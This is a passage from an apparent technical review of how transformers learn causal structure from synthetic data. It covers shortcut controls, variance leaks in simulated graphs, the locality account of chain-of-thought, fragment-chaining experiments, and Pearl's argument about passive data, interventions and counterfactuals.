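Researchers disagree about whether to train on such cases. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) proves that if the training distribution includes SCMs that break the conditions for identifiability, the resulting predictions cannot give consistent estimates of causal effects, even with infinite data. It recommends training only on a setting in which the effect is identifiable. Robertson and colleagues want their model to express uncertainty when the records don't determine the effect, and report that it does, though they don't claim it can recover every effect. In a study of generalisation, restricting the SCMs to identifiable cases gives each question one right answer, but the study then cannot test whether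 a model recognises an unidentifiable case.

The training distribution can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable, by teaching the model assumptions that are false for the test. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, trained transformers to decide which of two variables causes the other. If the mechanism is linear and the noise is Gaussian, both directions generally fit the data equally well. With a nonlinear mechanism and additive noise, usually only one direction fits. Most of their models made almost no errors on new data from the class of SCMs they were trained on, but the models failed to generalise to other types of mechanism or noise, including types for which the direction is identifiable. Training on several identifiable classes together improved generalisation.

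Limited evidence in the prompt also lowers the best possible score. Xun found that even a perfect interpolator would sometimes infer the wrong direction for an effect from four noisy samples.

### Controls against shortcuts

High accuracy on new samples from the same generator is weak evidence of reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on logic problems written as text. They chose a class of problems that BERT could solve perfectly with the right weights. The trained model was almost perfect on test problems sampled in the same way as the training problems, but it failed on problems from the same class that were sampled differently. It had learned statistical features that correlate with the answers, and the researchers found that removing all such features from the data at once is infeasible. A better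 test is therefore to change how the generator samples problems and check whether accuracy stays high.

It also helps to calculate how well simple strategies would do. The overall frequency of the target is one such baseline. Lu and colleagues go further and, in their main analysis, drop questions for which the observation or intervention makes no measurable difference to the answer. Lampinen and colleagues compare their agent with four strategies that don't use the full causal structure:

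- repeating whichever action led to the highest value of the goal variable
- choosing the action that changed the goal variable most, and reversing it if the change was negative
- following the plain correlations
- following the correlations after controlling for the other variables

These four strategies often choose the same action as the expert, so a high reward would not rule out that the agent was using one of them. The agent's actions matched the expert's more often than they matched those of any of the four strategies.

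Other controls test why a training set works. Prystawski and colleagues also train on documents that group variables by the wrong graph, and on documents that show nearly every variable, to find out whether grouping causally related variables matters. When a model does better after generating intermediate variables, they check that irrelevant ones don't help as much, since the benefit might otherwise come from the longer output.

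Comparisons between corpora can also be confounded. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether models learn better from corpora with many examples of a rare pattern. If she samples corpora and picks those with many examples, she also favours generators that tend to produce the pattern, and these may be easier to learn for other reasons. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) separates the two effects for probabilistic finite automata, which are simple random text generators. It compares selecting corpora that have a property, which gives P(Y | X), with setting the property by intervention, which gives P(Y | do(X)). Here X is the property and Y is how well the trained model scores against the known generator.

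Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* how much a missing control can matter. They had trained a network to forecast time series, and its weights seemed to reveal causal structure. Interventional data appeared to increase the network's advantage over a standard regression method in all 12 configurations tested (p < 10⁻⁵). But the runs with interventions also had more data, which accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the effect. The "interventions" had also replaced a variable with fresh random values at every step. When the researchers held it constant instead, as in do(X=c), only 3 of the 12 configurations still showed a significant advantage. A classical statistical method showed the remaining effect too, more strongly in the larger systems. Repeating the original experiment with 20 random seeds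 had made the measurements more precise but had not removed these confounds.

### When the generator gives away the graph

Some shortcuts come from the way the experimenter samples the SCM. For example, in a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, suppose X₁ is noise with variance 1 and each later variable equals its cause plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

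Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this happens in standard tests of causal discovery, the task of inferring a graph from data. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means variance gives the causal order exactly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice. They built a deliberately naive method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the naive method did no better than a random ordering, and the leading algorithms also failed to recover the graph.

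The variance of real measurements depends on their units, so a rule that relies on variance can fail when someone switches from metres to yards. On a real dataset of protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57. Herman, Wahl and colleagues add in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) that the modeller chooses how many ancestors a variable has in an SCM. If a scientist leaves X₁ out of the chain, the variances of X₂ and X₃ are still 2 and 3. Variance that grows with the number of ancestors therefore reflects how the simulation was set up more than any property of real systems.

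Comparing a model with the ideal predictor would not reveal this leak. If every SCM in training has unit weights and unit noise, variance is evidence of causal order, and the ideal predictor uses it. The experimenter can detect the leak only by changing the generator or running a naive sorting method alongside the model.

Rescaling the finished data removes the differences in variance, but the correlations still give a clue to the causal order. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, and a fourth variable would have a correlation of 0.87 with X₃. The correlations rise along the chain because the new noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, used a related pattern in another naive method, which sorts variables by how well all the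 others predict them. This score, R², doesn't depend on units. The method would wrongly put X₃ before X₂ in the three-variable chain, but it matched or beat established algorithms on common simulated benchmarks.

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) rescales each variable during generation, before it affects the next one. In the chain, every variable then passes on a variance of 1 and receives new noise with variance 1, so every link has a correlation of 0.71. This removes varsortability and most of the R² pattern. Herman and colleagues found that a mild reverse pattern remains in dense graphs, and argue that some pattern of this kind is natural. A common cause of many variables is easy to predict from its effects, because their separate noise partly cancels out, whereas a variable's causes don't help to predict its own noise. They propose drawing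 the weights so that a variable's mechanism depends on how many direct causes it has but not on its place in the graph.

Most of this research concerns continuous variables, but a corpus of yes/no variables can leak in a similar way. Under the Beta(1/5, 1/5) rule, a variable without causes usually has the same value in nearly every sample, and its average variance is 0.071. A variable with one cause mixes two such probabilities, so its overall frequency is less extreme and its average variance rises to 0.097, then to 0.106 one step further down a chain. This makes little difference to Prystawski and colleagues, who ask for probabilities rather than the direction of arrows. But in a test of causal direction, a model could beat chance just by guessing that the variable with the more even split of 0s and 1s is the effect.

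## Combining facts that never appeared together in training

Language models often answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought. This is puzzling because the steps add no new data about the world. Prystawski and colleagues built their synthetic corpora to test one explanation, the locality hypothesis.

A web document usually covers a few closely connected topics. One page may discuss salt and blood pressure, and another blood pressure and strokes. A model can learn each of these links well, but if few pages mention both salt and strokes, it has little direct evidence connecting them. If it writes about blood pressure as an intermediate step, it can combine the two links it knows. On this hypothesis, intermediate steps help because of how facts are spread across documents, and should stop helping if the facts are spread differently. Many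 real pages mention salt and strokes together, so the main tests of the hypothesis use invented graphs.

### Chaining two links

Take a chain A → B → C of yes/no variables in which A is 1 half of the time, with these mechanisms:

- P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.2
- P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1

Some training documents show A with B and others show B with C, but none shows A with C. How likely is C=1 when A=1? Fixing B blocks the only path between A and C, so the answer follows from the two links:

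P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The same sum for A=0 gives 0.24. A model that ignored A would give 0.485, the overall rate of C, in both cases.

Next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for directly giving C=1 a probability of 0.73 after A=1, because C never appears after A in the training text. The network may still combine the two links in its weights, but training doesn't require it to. If the model writes B first, each step is closer to a prediction it was trained to make. After A=1 it writes B=1 nine times in ten, and it then gives C=1 a probability of 0.8 if B=1 or 0.1 if B=0. The average of these probabilities over many attempts approaches 0.73.

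A single attempt is much less useful, because it gives either 0.8 or 0.1. Its expected squared error, averaged over A=1 and A=0, is 0.061, no better than the 0.060 from always answering with the overall rate. Averaging ten attempts cuts the error to 0.006.

### Training on neighbourhoods of a large graph

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on the held-out pairs in their ten graphs of 100 variables. The neighbourhood that a training document covered could extend beyond a variable's direct neighbours. Its size varied from document to document, and the researchers tried two distributions for it. They then obtained the probability of a target variable, given an observed one, in three ways:

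- In direct prediction, the model gives the probability of the target immediately.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers choose intermediate variables that d-separate the observed variable from the target, and the model fills in their values one at a time. This stands for ideal reasoning.
- In free generation, the model chooses the intermediate variables as well as their values, and continues until it names the target.

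The last two methods average over ten attempts. For the chain, the final prompt of one attempt might be:

```
target: C   A=1  B=1  C=
```

The prompt still contains A, although the model has never seen A and C in one document. To answer well, the model has to rely on B and ignore A, so even the guided version requires some generalisation.

Models trained on true neighbourhoods estimated held-out pairs more accurately with either free or scaffolded generation than with direct prediction. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, even though no training document contained a worked solution. The documents listed variables in random order, so the models could only have learned which variables tend to occur together, but this was enough for them to generate useful steps. The variables they generated d-separated the observed variable from the target in 70 per cent of attempts.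 The figure was 34 per cent for models trained on documents that grouped variables by the wrong graph, which is a useful baseline because those models had no good way to learn which variables lie between two others.

The wrongly grouped documents were still partial views of the world, but the variables in them usually had little influence on each other. Writing out steps no longer helped, and the models' answers stayed close to the overall rate of the target. Writing out steps therefore helps only if the short documents group variables that strongly affect one another.

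With documents that showed nearly every variable, direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together. Free generation was slightly worse, probably because sampling the intermediate values added noise. Generating irrelevant intermediate variables gave results much like direct prediction, so longer output alone doesn't explain the benefit. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports a comparable result for natural language, where Wikipedia text on the right topic reproduced almost none of the benefit of reasoning text. (That work also stresses "local" structure, but it means words close together within the reasoning, not facts that share a document.)

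The pattern held for models with 4.5 million to 87 million parameters. But with only one or two attempts, both kinds of generation had a higher error than direct prediction, and they had a lower error only with more than three. This limits the comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought, where a user often sees one attempt. However, sampling noise matters less when the intermediate facts are nearly certain, such as a person's birthplace.

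Prystawski and colleagues also trained a model on fully observed documents without holding out any pairs, so that it could learn every test relation directly. Direct prediction then needed about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that local documents with free generation reached after about 200 million, even though the local documents never showed the test pairs together. With still more training, the fully observed model could do better. The local approach uses less training text, but free generation needs extra computation for every question.

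Direct prediction on held-out pairs also improved when the neighbourhoods were right. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that a model which often sees A=1 with B=1, and B=1 with C=0, may come to associate A=1 with C=0 in its weights. A model can therefore combine some facts without writing out the steps, though writing them out improved accuracy in these experiments.

### What the theorem assumes

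Prystawski and colleagues call the advantage of chaining over direct prediction the "reasoning gap", and they prove that it exists in a simplified case. The variables form a directed chain, and each training document shows just two adjacent ones. The learner is not a transformer but an idealised one that can choose any probability distribution q. It picks the one that minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

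The first term is the usual average penalty on text from the training distribution p. The second is the same penalty on sequences drawn from the uniform distribution u, and it discourages confident predictions. For adjacent variables, the best q is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For variables that never appear together, only the second term applies, so the best q is the uniform guess, which is 0.5 for a yes/no variable.

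Suppose the mixture is half and half in the chain example. The learner then estimates P(B=1 | A=1) as 0.7 instead of 0.9, P(C=1 | B=1) as 0.65 instead of 0.8, and P(C=1 | B=0) as 0.3 instead of 0.1. Chaining these gives 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.545, which is still far from 0.73 but closer than the direct answer of 0.5. By the theorem, chaining has a smaller squared bias than direct prediction for any two non-adjacent variables.

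The proof in the paper's appendix also assumes that the true probabilities are "doubly stochastic". For yes/no variables, this means that P(C=1 | B=1) and P(C=1 | B=0) add up to 1, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. If A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is every later variable in such a chain, and the uniform guess equals the overall rate. The example above doesn't meet this condition, since 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9, but chaining still does better there.

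Outside this special case the two numbers differ, and the theory no longer matches the experiments. If C were 1 in only 5 per cent of cases, the idealised learner would answer 0.5 for an unseen pair, while the trained transformers tended towards overall rates, which would be 0.05 here. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict this fallback. The uniform guess comes entirely from the added penalty term, because the training text does not determine the answer for an unseen pair. They note that they could relax the doubly stochastic condition by assuming a learner that mixes true probabilities with overall rates, which would also be closer to the transformers' behaviour. The theorem is best read as a proof that a cautious learner can have a reasoning gap, since the evidence that transformers have one comes from the experiments.

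### Fragments in training, whole chains at test

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) designed a related task called "Fragmented at Training, Chained at Testing", in which the values along a chain are exact. The variables are letters with whole-number values, and each arrow adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If A → B adds 1 and B → C adds 2, then A=100 implies B=101 and C=103.

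The training documents contain short pieces of a longer chain, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values. Meaningless context words precede each letter to make the text less tidy. In the test, the model gets the first letter, its value and the name of the last letter, and has to write out the whole chain. Training and test documents can both include worked examples, which are earlier sequences with the same letters in the same order but different numbers.

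A transformer with three layers and three attention heads per layer almost never wrote the right letters in the right order without an example in the prompt. (Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.) But when the researchers supplied the correct steps so far, the same model almost always gave the right next value. One complete worked example sharply raised accuracy on the whole chain. More examples either didn't help further or lowered accuracy somewhat.

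Success also depended on the ratio of fragment length in training to the length of the full chain. Performance was weak below a ratio of 0.3 and approached 100 per cent at 0.3, where a model trained on three letters at a time must produce a chain of ten. The threshold is approximate, because Yin and Wang tried only a limited set of lengths, but larger GPT-2 models showed the same pattern.

They also varied the network, using chains of five letters and fragments of up to three. Each row gives the result with the best number of worked examples:

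| Transformer | Letters correct (%) | Values correct (%) | Whole chain correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 3 heads | 99.6 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 76.8 | 100 | 76.6 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 77.6 | 100 | 77.6 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 2.6 | 100 | 2.2 |

Transformers thus needed at least two layers and two heads for near-perfect results, though some smaller ones still got most chains right. Even the smallest could calculate values, so the smaller ones lacked a reliable way to determine the order. Networks without attention got at most 2.2 per cent of whole chains right.

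### How the trained network copies and calculates

Yin and Wang explain these results with two operations. The first copies the order of the letters from the worked example. It uses induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. In the first layer, a head adds information about the two letters before each comma to that comma's representation. If the model has just written A=105 and a comma, a head in the second layer finds the comma in the worked example that comes after A and B, and the model continues with B. A single layer struggles with this lookup because it takes two stages.

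The second operation calculates the value. At the equals sign after B, the model attends to the value of B's direct cause, A, and applies the amount for that arrow. To check this, Yin and Wang replaced one earlier value with a random number. They then trained a linear probe (a simple function for reading information from a network's internal numbers) to recover the random number from the network's internal state at the equals sign. The probe was right 74 to 84 per cent of the time when the replaced value belonged to the direct cause, and at most 12 per cent of the time when it belonged to another letter.

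They also proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out both operations to any desired accuracy, and that the same procedure is optimal for both the training fragments and the full test chains if the prompt contains an example. This explains how training on fragments could produce a network that handles whole chains. However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The attention patterns and the probe suggest that training finds something similar, but disabling the attention heads would be a stronger test than observing them.

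### How much the worked examples give away

Prystawski and colleagues' models produced useful steps without any worked examples, while Yin and Wang's needed at least one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks have different requirements. In Prystawski and colleagues' free-generation test, a trace can help even if it includes unnecessary steps or misses a variable, because the score depends only on the final probability, averaged over ten attempts. Yin and Wang's model has to produce every letter of the chain in order.

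The training text also mixes unrelated letters in with the related ones. Without an example, even an ideal predictor could not know which letter comes next, and it would often write an unrelated one. Failure without examples is therefore weak evidence that a transformer cannot find a route through a graph.

With an example in the prompt, the model no longer needs to find the route. It copies the order and applies one familiar rule at each arrow, with the value it needs already written a few tokens earlier. Because every arrow adds a fixed amount, one example with A=100, B=101 and C=103 also shows that B is always A plus 1 and C is always B plus 2, so a model could in principle fill in the values from the prompt alone. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the values were also near-perfect without any example, when the model had only its training to rely on.

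Yin and Wang demonstrate most clearly that rules learned from fragments keep working in long sequences unlike any in training. The evidence that a model can choose the intermediate steps itself comes from free generation, where it did so with moderate reliability. Two further controls would help to show which features of the examples matter. An example with the right order but inconsistent values would test whether the order is enough, and an example from a different chain would test whether the format alone helps.

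### Facts in separate natural-language documents

Natural-language experiments partly support the locality hypothesis. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they were at chance. (Fine-tuned models also fail to compose new causal chains.)

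When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of these questions without steps. This fits the locality hypothesis closely, because the only planned change was which facts shared a document. Unlike in the synthetic-graph experiments, the training data also included solved questions, with and without steps, covering 450 of the 693 invented families. The test used the other 243.

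In a second experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was, for example, Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the new fact with one from pretraining. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, although no document could have mentioned both the invented person and the language's creator. It knew who had created the language only about 65 per cent of the time, so it could not have scored 100 per cent even if it had combined the facts perfectly. A model can therefore sometimes combine two facts directly when they never appeared in the same document, though it does so more easily when they did.

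Balesni and colleagues also suggest that writing out the steps helps because of how the network retrieves facts. To answer the question about Russ, a model must first retrieve "Hay" as an answer and then use it as the starting point for a second lookup. The internal form in which it retrieves the name may not suit the second lookup, and writing the name down turns it back into ordinary input. The better results with shared documents are also consistent with this explanation, because a model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing when both appear in the same document. The two explanations could both be true, and this experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

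In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine facts learned from web-scale text. They wrote questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born, and kept only those whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public corpora. They scored a model only on questions where it knew both component facts. GPT-4o, one of the best of the 2024 models they tested, combined the facts 7.6 per cent of the time when it answered without writing out its steps and 92.8 per cent of the time when it wrote them out.

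The low figure mostly reflects questions linked by a year, which made up 96 per cent of the set. Without intermediate steps, GPT-4o answered 5.7 per cent of these correctly, compared with 84.5 per cent of questions linked by a country, such as those about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. Documents containing both ends of a question cannot explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues had excluded them. They speculate that country facts may have appeared together, or already combined, more often in the pretraining data.

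They also built a comparison set without the filters against shortcuts. On this set, models succeeded without intermediate steps about three times as often on average, as one would expect if shared documents make direct answers possible. But the set also kept questions that a model could guess from the wording alone, so the increase isn't due only to shared documents.

Most of these models' developers do not publish their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents were a substitute for it. For the open model OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues had every training sequence in order. Among 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, it combined them without written steps in 13 cases. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts first and the combined answer later, without ever seeing the two ends of the chain together. This is good evidence that a web-trained model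 occasionally combines facts, but it doesn't show why the model did so in those 12 cases and not in others. Testing the locality hypothesis more directly would require pretraining the same model on two corpora that contain the same facts but distribute them differently across documents, then measuring how much written steps help in each case.

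## What passive text can teach about interventions and counterfactuals

Prystawski and colleagues asked their models only about association, meaning how likely one variable is to be 1 given that another is. A model could answer every such question correctly and still predict that treating all the patients would lead to 45 per cent recovery, when the right figure is 65. Pearl argued in 2018 that systems trained to predict passive data can answer only questions about association. Three later studies with known SCMs suggest that he was too pessimistic, but each used training data that were more helpful than web text in important ways.

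### Pearl's argument, step by step

Pearl's argument runs as follows:

1. To answer a question at one level of the causal hierarchy, one needs information from that level or a higher one.
2. Passive observation gives information about association only, however large the dataset.
3. A machine learning system optimises some property of the data it observes, without reference to the world outside the data.
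4. It doesn't matter which property it optimises, because no calculation can add information that the data lack.
5. Such a system therefore stays at the level of association.

One of Pearl's examples is a seller who wants to know what will happen if the price doubles. The seller can't work this out from sales records, because past price increases happened under other market conditions and customers may react differently this time. Pearl included step 4 to answer researchers who said that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it also tries to avoid overfitting (matching accidental details of the training data).

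The causal hierarchy theorem supports step 1, and step 4 is hard to dispute. For language models, the problem is in steps 2 and 3, which assume that everything a system observes passively is observational data.

### Reading about other people's experiments

Data are passive if the learner did not choose them. Passive data can be interventional rather than observational, as when a medical student reads the results of a randomised trial. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about the web, which contains many scientific articles and accounts of people debugging programs. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) make the same point in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, using *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as their example. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. Before she eats a cake, she works out how she could reach the garden whether it made her larger or smaller.

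A model can learn directly from such reports through next-token prediction. Suppose the patient corpus includes documents from a randomised trial, marked with "do", and recovery follows "do(X=1)" in 65 per cent of cases and "X=1" in 45 per cent. The model minimises its penalty by predicting recovery with the matching probability after each prompt, so it learns the effect of the intervention through the same objective as the association. Step 4 of Pearl's argument still holds, because the extra information came from the trial, not the objective.

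However, the text has to make clear which data came from an intervention. Suppose half the documents come from the trial and half from the hospital, and none mentions its source. Recovery would follow treatment 55 per cent of the time (the average of 65 and 45), and it would follow no treatment 55 per cent of the time too. An ideal predictor of this text would give recovery the same probability with or without treatment, as if treatment made no difference. Web pages often explain where a finding comes from, but a headline about coffee drinkers living longer may not.

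The distinction between passive and observational data shows only that text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl complained in 2018 that no learning machine could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. According to the causal parrots conjecture, text does contain causal facts, but models merely repeat them. Pearl took a similar view in a 2023 interview, according to Butkus (2025). Testing that view requires questions whose answers are not in the training text.

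### Learning how to experiment

A passive learner could go beyond the interventions in its training data by learning how to experiment and then running its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues explain why this is possible in principle. Suppose the training records show an expert who first sets each variable in turn to see what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first phase is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it in a new system. The imitator then has the same information as the expert and only has to use the results to choose a good action. The causal hierarchy doesn't prevent it from learning that step from examples.

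Each episode of their main experiment uses a new graph over five variables, A to E. Each variable has at most two causes, with weights between −2 and 2, and the program adds noise and applies a mild nonlinearity. The agent has five steps to experiment. At each step it can set any variable to 4 or −4, and it sees all the values before and after. Then it receives a goal variable, whose value it must make as large as possible. The agent is a transformer that learns only to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next token, and it doesn't choose its own actions until the test.

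The agent earned close to the maximum reward, although the tests relied on the link from D to E, which never occurred in training. When the researchers removed the nonlinearity, correlations became a better guide. The agent's choices were still closer to the expert's than to those of the four simpler strategies, but by a smaller margin.

The agent's success is somewhat surprising, because an ideal predictor of the expert's actions would fail this test. It would give zero probability to any graph in which D causes E, so however strongly E responded to D, it would attribute the response to noise. To pass, the network had to treat D as it had learned to treat other variables. The training data encouraged this only indirectly, by including many other pairs of variables that did affect each other. The result is therefore evidence about how transformers generalise from varied examples, rather than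 about what the training data strictly implied.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could choose which experiments to run. In the ten-variable version, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to set each of those five once and ignore the rest, even when it had never seen those five together. It again matched the expert better than the simpler strategies, but the correlational strategies were a weak comparison here. With so few samples, an irrelevant variable often correlated with the goal by chance, and the irrelevant variables' lower variance inflated their regression slopes.

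### What the agent needs in order to succeed

The agent needs to be able to intervene at test time. When the researchers replaced the experimental phase with five steps of watching, in both training and testing, the agent performed far worse than one that could experiment. It did worse still when they removed the phase. So passive training taught the agent a method for finding causes, but the evidence about each new graph came from its own interventions. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The result applies most naturally to a language model that can use tools or ask someone to run a test, and applies less to one that must answer at once from what it has read.

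Success also depended on the variety of graphs in training. The main experiment allowed 1,277 graph structures, each with endless possible weights. Lampinen and colleagues then forbade further links while keeping the same tests:

| Links absent from training | Training structures | Performance on new structures |
|---|---|---|
| D never affects E | 1,277 | Close to optimal |
| Neither A nor D affects C or E | 428 | Weaker, but some generalisation |
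| None of A, D and E affects B, C or E | 195 | Poor, with overfitting as training went on |

The restrictions changed both the number of structures and which links the agent saw. With 1,277 structures, A, B and C could all affect E, but with 428 or 195, only B and C could. The agent may have done worse because it had seen fewer graphs, or because it had seen fewer variables affect E. Removing graphs at random, without forbidding any more links, would separate the two explanations.

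The agent generalised better to a change of mechanism. After training on linear SCMs, it achieved over 75 per cent of the optimal reward on nonlinear ones.

Another condition is that the expert knew nothing the agent could not see, because she worked out each graph from experiments in the same record. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a warning from Pedro Ortega and others (2021) about confounders. If the patient records omit severity, treatment in the records is a sign of severe illness. A model that has learned this may take its own decision to treat as a sign of severe illness too, and predict 45 per cent recovery. But its own decision is an intervention, so it is not evidence of severity. People who write on the web often act on knowledge that they don't write down, so a model that imitates them could make this mistake, while Lampinen and colleagues' agent could not.

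### When explanations settle what experience cannot

Lampinen and colleagues' second set of experiments uses a simple visual world where objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determines the reward, and the agent, which isn't told which one, must pick the object that is unique in that feature. It first gets three trials with a wand that changes a feature of an object. It can, for example, make an object the only square one and see whether choosing it brings a reward. The agent learned to experiment in this world too, including with new combinations of features. It did much better when training also required it to predict short explanations, such as that shape was the right feature and this object was uniquely square.

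In a further test, explanations supplied information that the training episodes lacked. The rewarded object in these episodes was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the three features were perfectly confounded and no amount of such experience could show which one earned the reward. At test time, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, while those trained on explanations about another feature tended to choose the object that was unique in that feature.

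The agents did not find the cause in the confounded data, because the data didn't determine one. The explanation told them which feature to use. Presumably a false explanation would have worked just as well, since nothing in training could contradict it. This makes explanations a powerful source of causal knowledge for a passive learner, but a risky one. The explanations in the experiment were consistent and came with the events they described. Explanations on the web often disagree, and many are wrong. (The test itself involved no interventions, as Lampinen and colleagues point out.)

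They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, on a text version of the game. Today's models are far more capable, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But Chinchilla was trained only to predict the next token, whereas developers now usually also train models by rewarding their outputs. In the prompt's four example games, the hidden feature was one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test game it was the third. Chinchilla could generalise to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

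To get that result, the researchers tried ten prompts for each condition on games with the two familiar features and kept the best. Chinchilla also did much worse when the player in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the right feature, especially if texture was the held-out feature. The player always tried texture last, so those examples never showed anyone testing it. Since Chinchilla's training data probably included many descriptions of people ruling out possibilities one by one, the prompt may have brought out an existing ability rather than taught a new one.

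### Counterfactuals about systems known only from experiments

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether a model that could not intervene could answer counterfactual questions about SCMs for which it had seen experimental results but no counterfactuals. They describe the work in a short conference paper and in a NeurIPS version with the same title.

Each SCM has four variables, V₁ to V₄, with this mechanism:

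V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i

Here U_j is Gaussian noise, w_jj is a constant and w_ij is the effect of an earlier variable on a later one. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible SCMs. Butkus and Kriegeskorte used all of them and gave each a four-letter label.

The training text has two kinds of string. A DATA string names an SCM, lists up to two interventions and gives one noisy sample of the values that result. An INFERENCE string names an SCM, states one or two observed values and up to two hypothetical interventions, and gives the exact mean and standard deviation of each variable in the counterfactual case. For an SCM in which V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = U₂ + 1 − V₁, two strings might look like this, leaving out V₃ and V₄:

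```
DATA       B K E M   DO V1 -1.0   V1 -1.0   V2 2.1
INFERENCE  B K E M   OBS V1 2.0   OBS V2 0.0   DO V1 -1.0   V2 3.0 0.0
```

The answer in the second string depends on the noise, which the observation gives as U₂ = 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. Setting V₁ to −1 and keeping this noise gives V₂ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The standard deviation is 0 because the observed values determine U₂ exactly. Without the observation, the best guess for V₂ would be 2.

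For 1,000 SCMs chosen at random, the model saw only DATA strings. For the rest it saw both kinds, ten of each per SCM in every round of training, for 300 rounds. The network was a GPT-style transformer with 12 layers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then tested it on 10,000 counterfactual questions and measured the average absolute error of its answers:

| SCMs | Error in mean, model | Error in mean, baseline | Error in standard deviation, model | Error in standard deviation, baseline |
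|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of string in training | 0.017 | 2.340 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| DATA strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 | 0.001 | 0.156 |

Numbers in the text have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means nearly all the answers were exactly right. If the questions were spread evenly over the SCMs, only about 170 concerned the held-out ones, but that is enough to show such a large difference.

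The baseline is very weak, since it gives the same average answer to every question. A better comparison would be a model that knows the SCM but ignores the observation, and so answers a question about intervention instead of a counterfactual. The network is unlikely to have done this. Butkus and Kriegeskorte drew the observed values uniformly between −5 and 5, so these values often imply much more noise than the SCM normally produces, and ignoring them would cause large errors.

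Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network discovered the held-out SCMs from the DATA strings, learned a general method of counterfactual inference from the other SCMs, and combined the two. This is a stronger result than repeating causal facts would be, because the training text contained no counterfactual answers for the held-out SCMs.

### Whether the labels could reveal the weights

Another possible explanation depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. If they had numbered the SCMs systematically, changing one weight at a time, each label would have encoded its SCM's weights. The network could have learned this code from the 58,049 ordinary SCMs and applied it to the other 1,000 without using their DATA strings.

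Butkus and Kriegeskorte call the labels arbitrary in the short paper but do not explain how they assigned them. The letters are the SCM's number in base 26, with A as 0, so A R T Q stands for 12,002. The numbering does not follow the most obvious systematic order, in which the number's ten base-3 digits would give the ten weights. In base 3, 12,002 is 0121110112, which has two 0s, six 1s and two 2s, but the paper's diagram of this SCM shows three weights of 0, two of 1 and five of −1. No assignment of digits to weights can make these match. SCM 39,124 fails the same check. Other regular orders are still possible.

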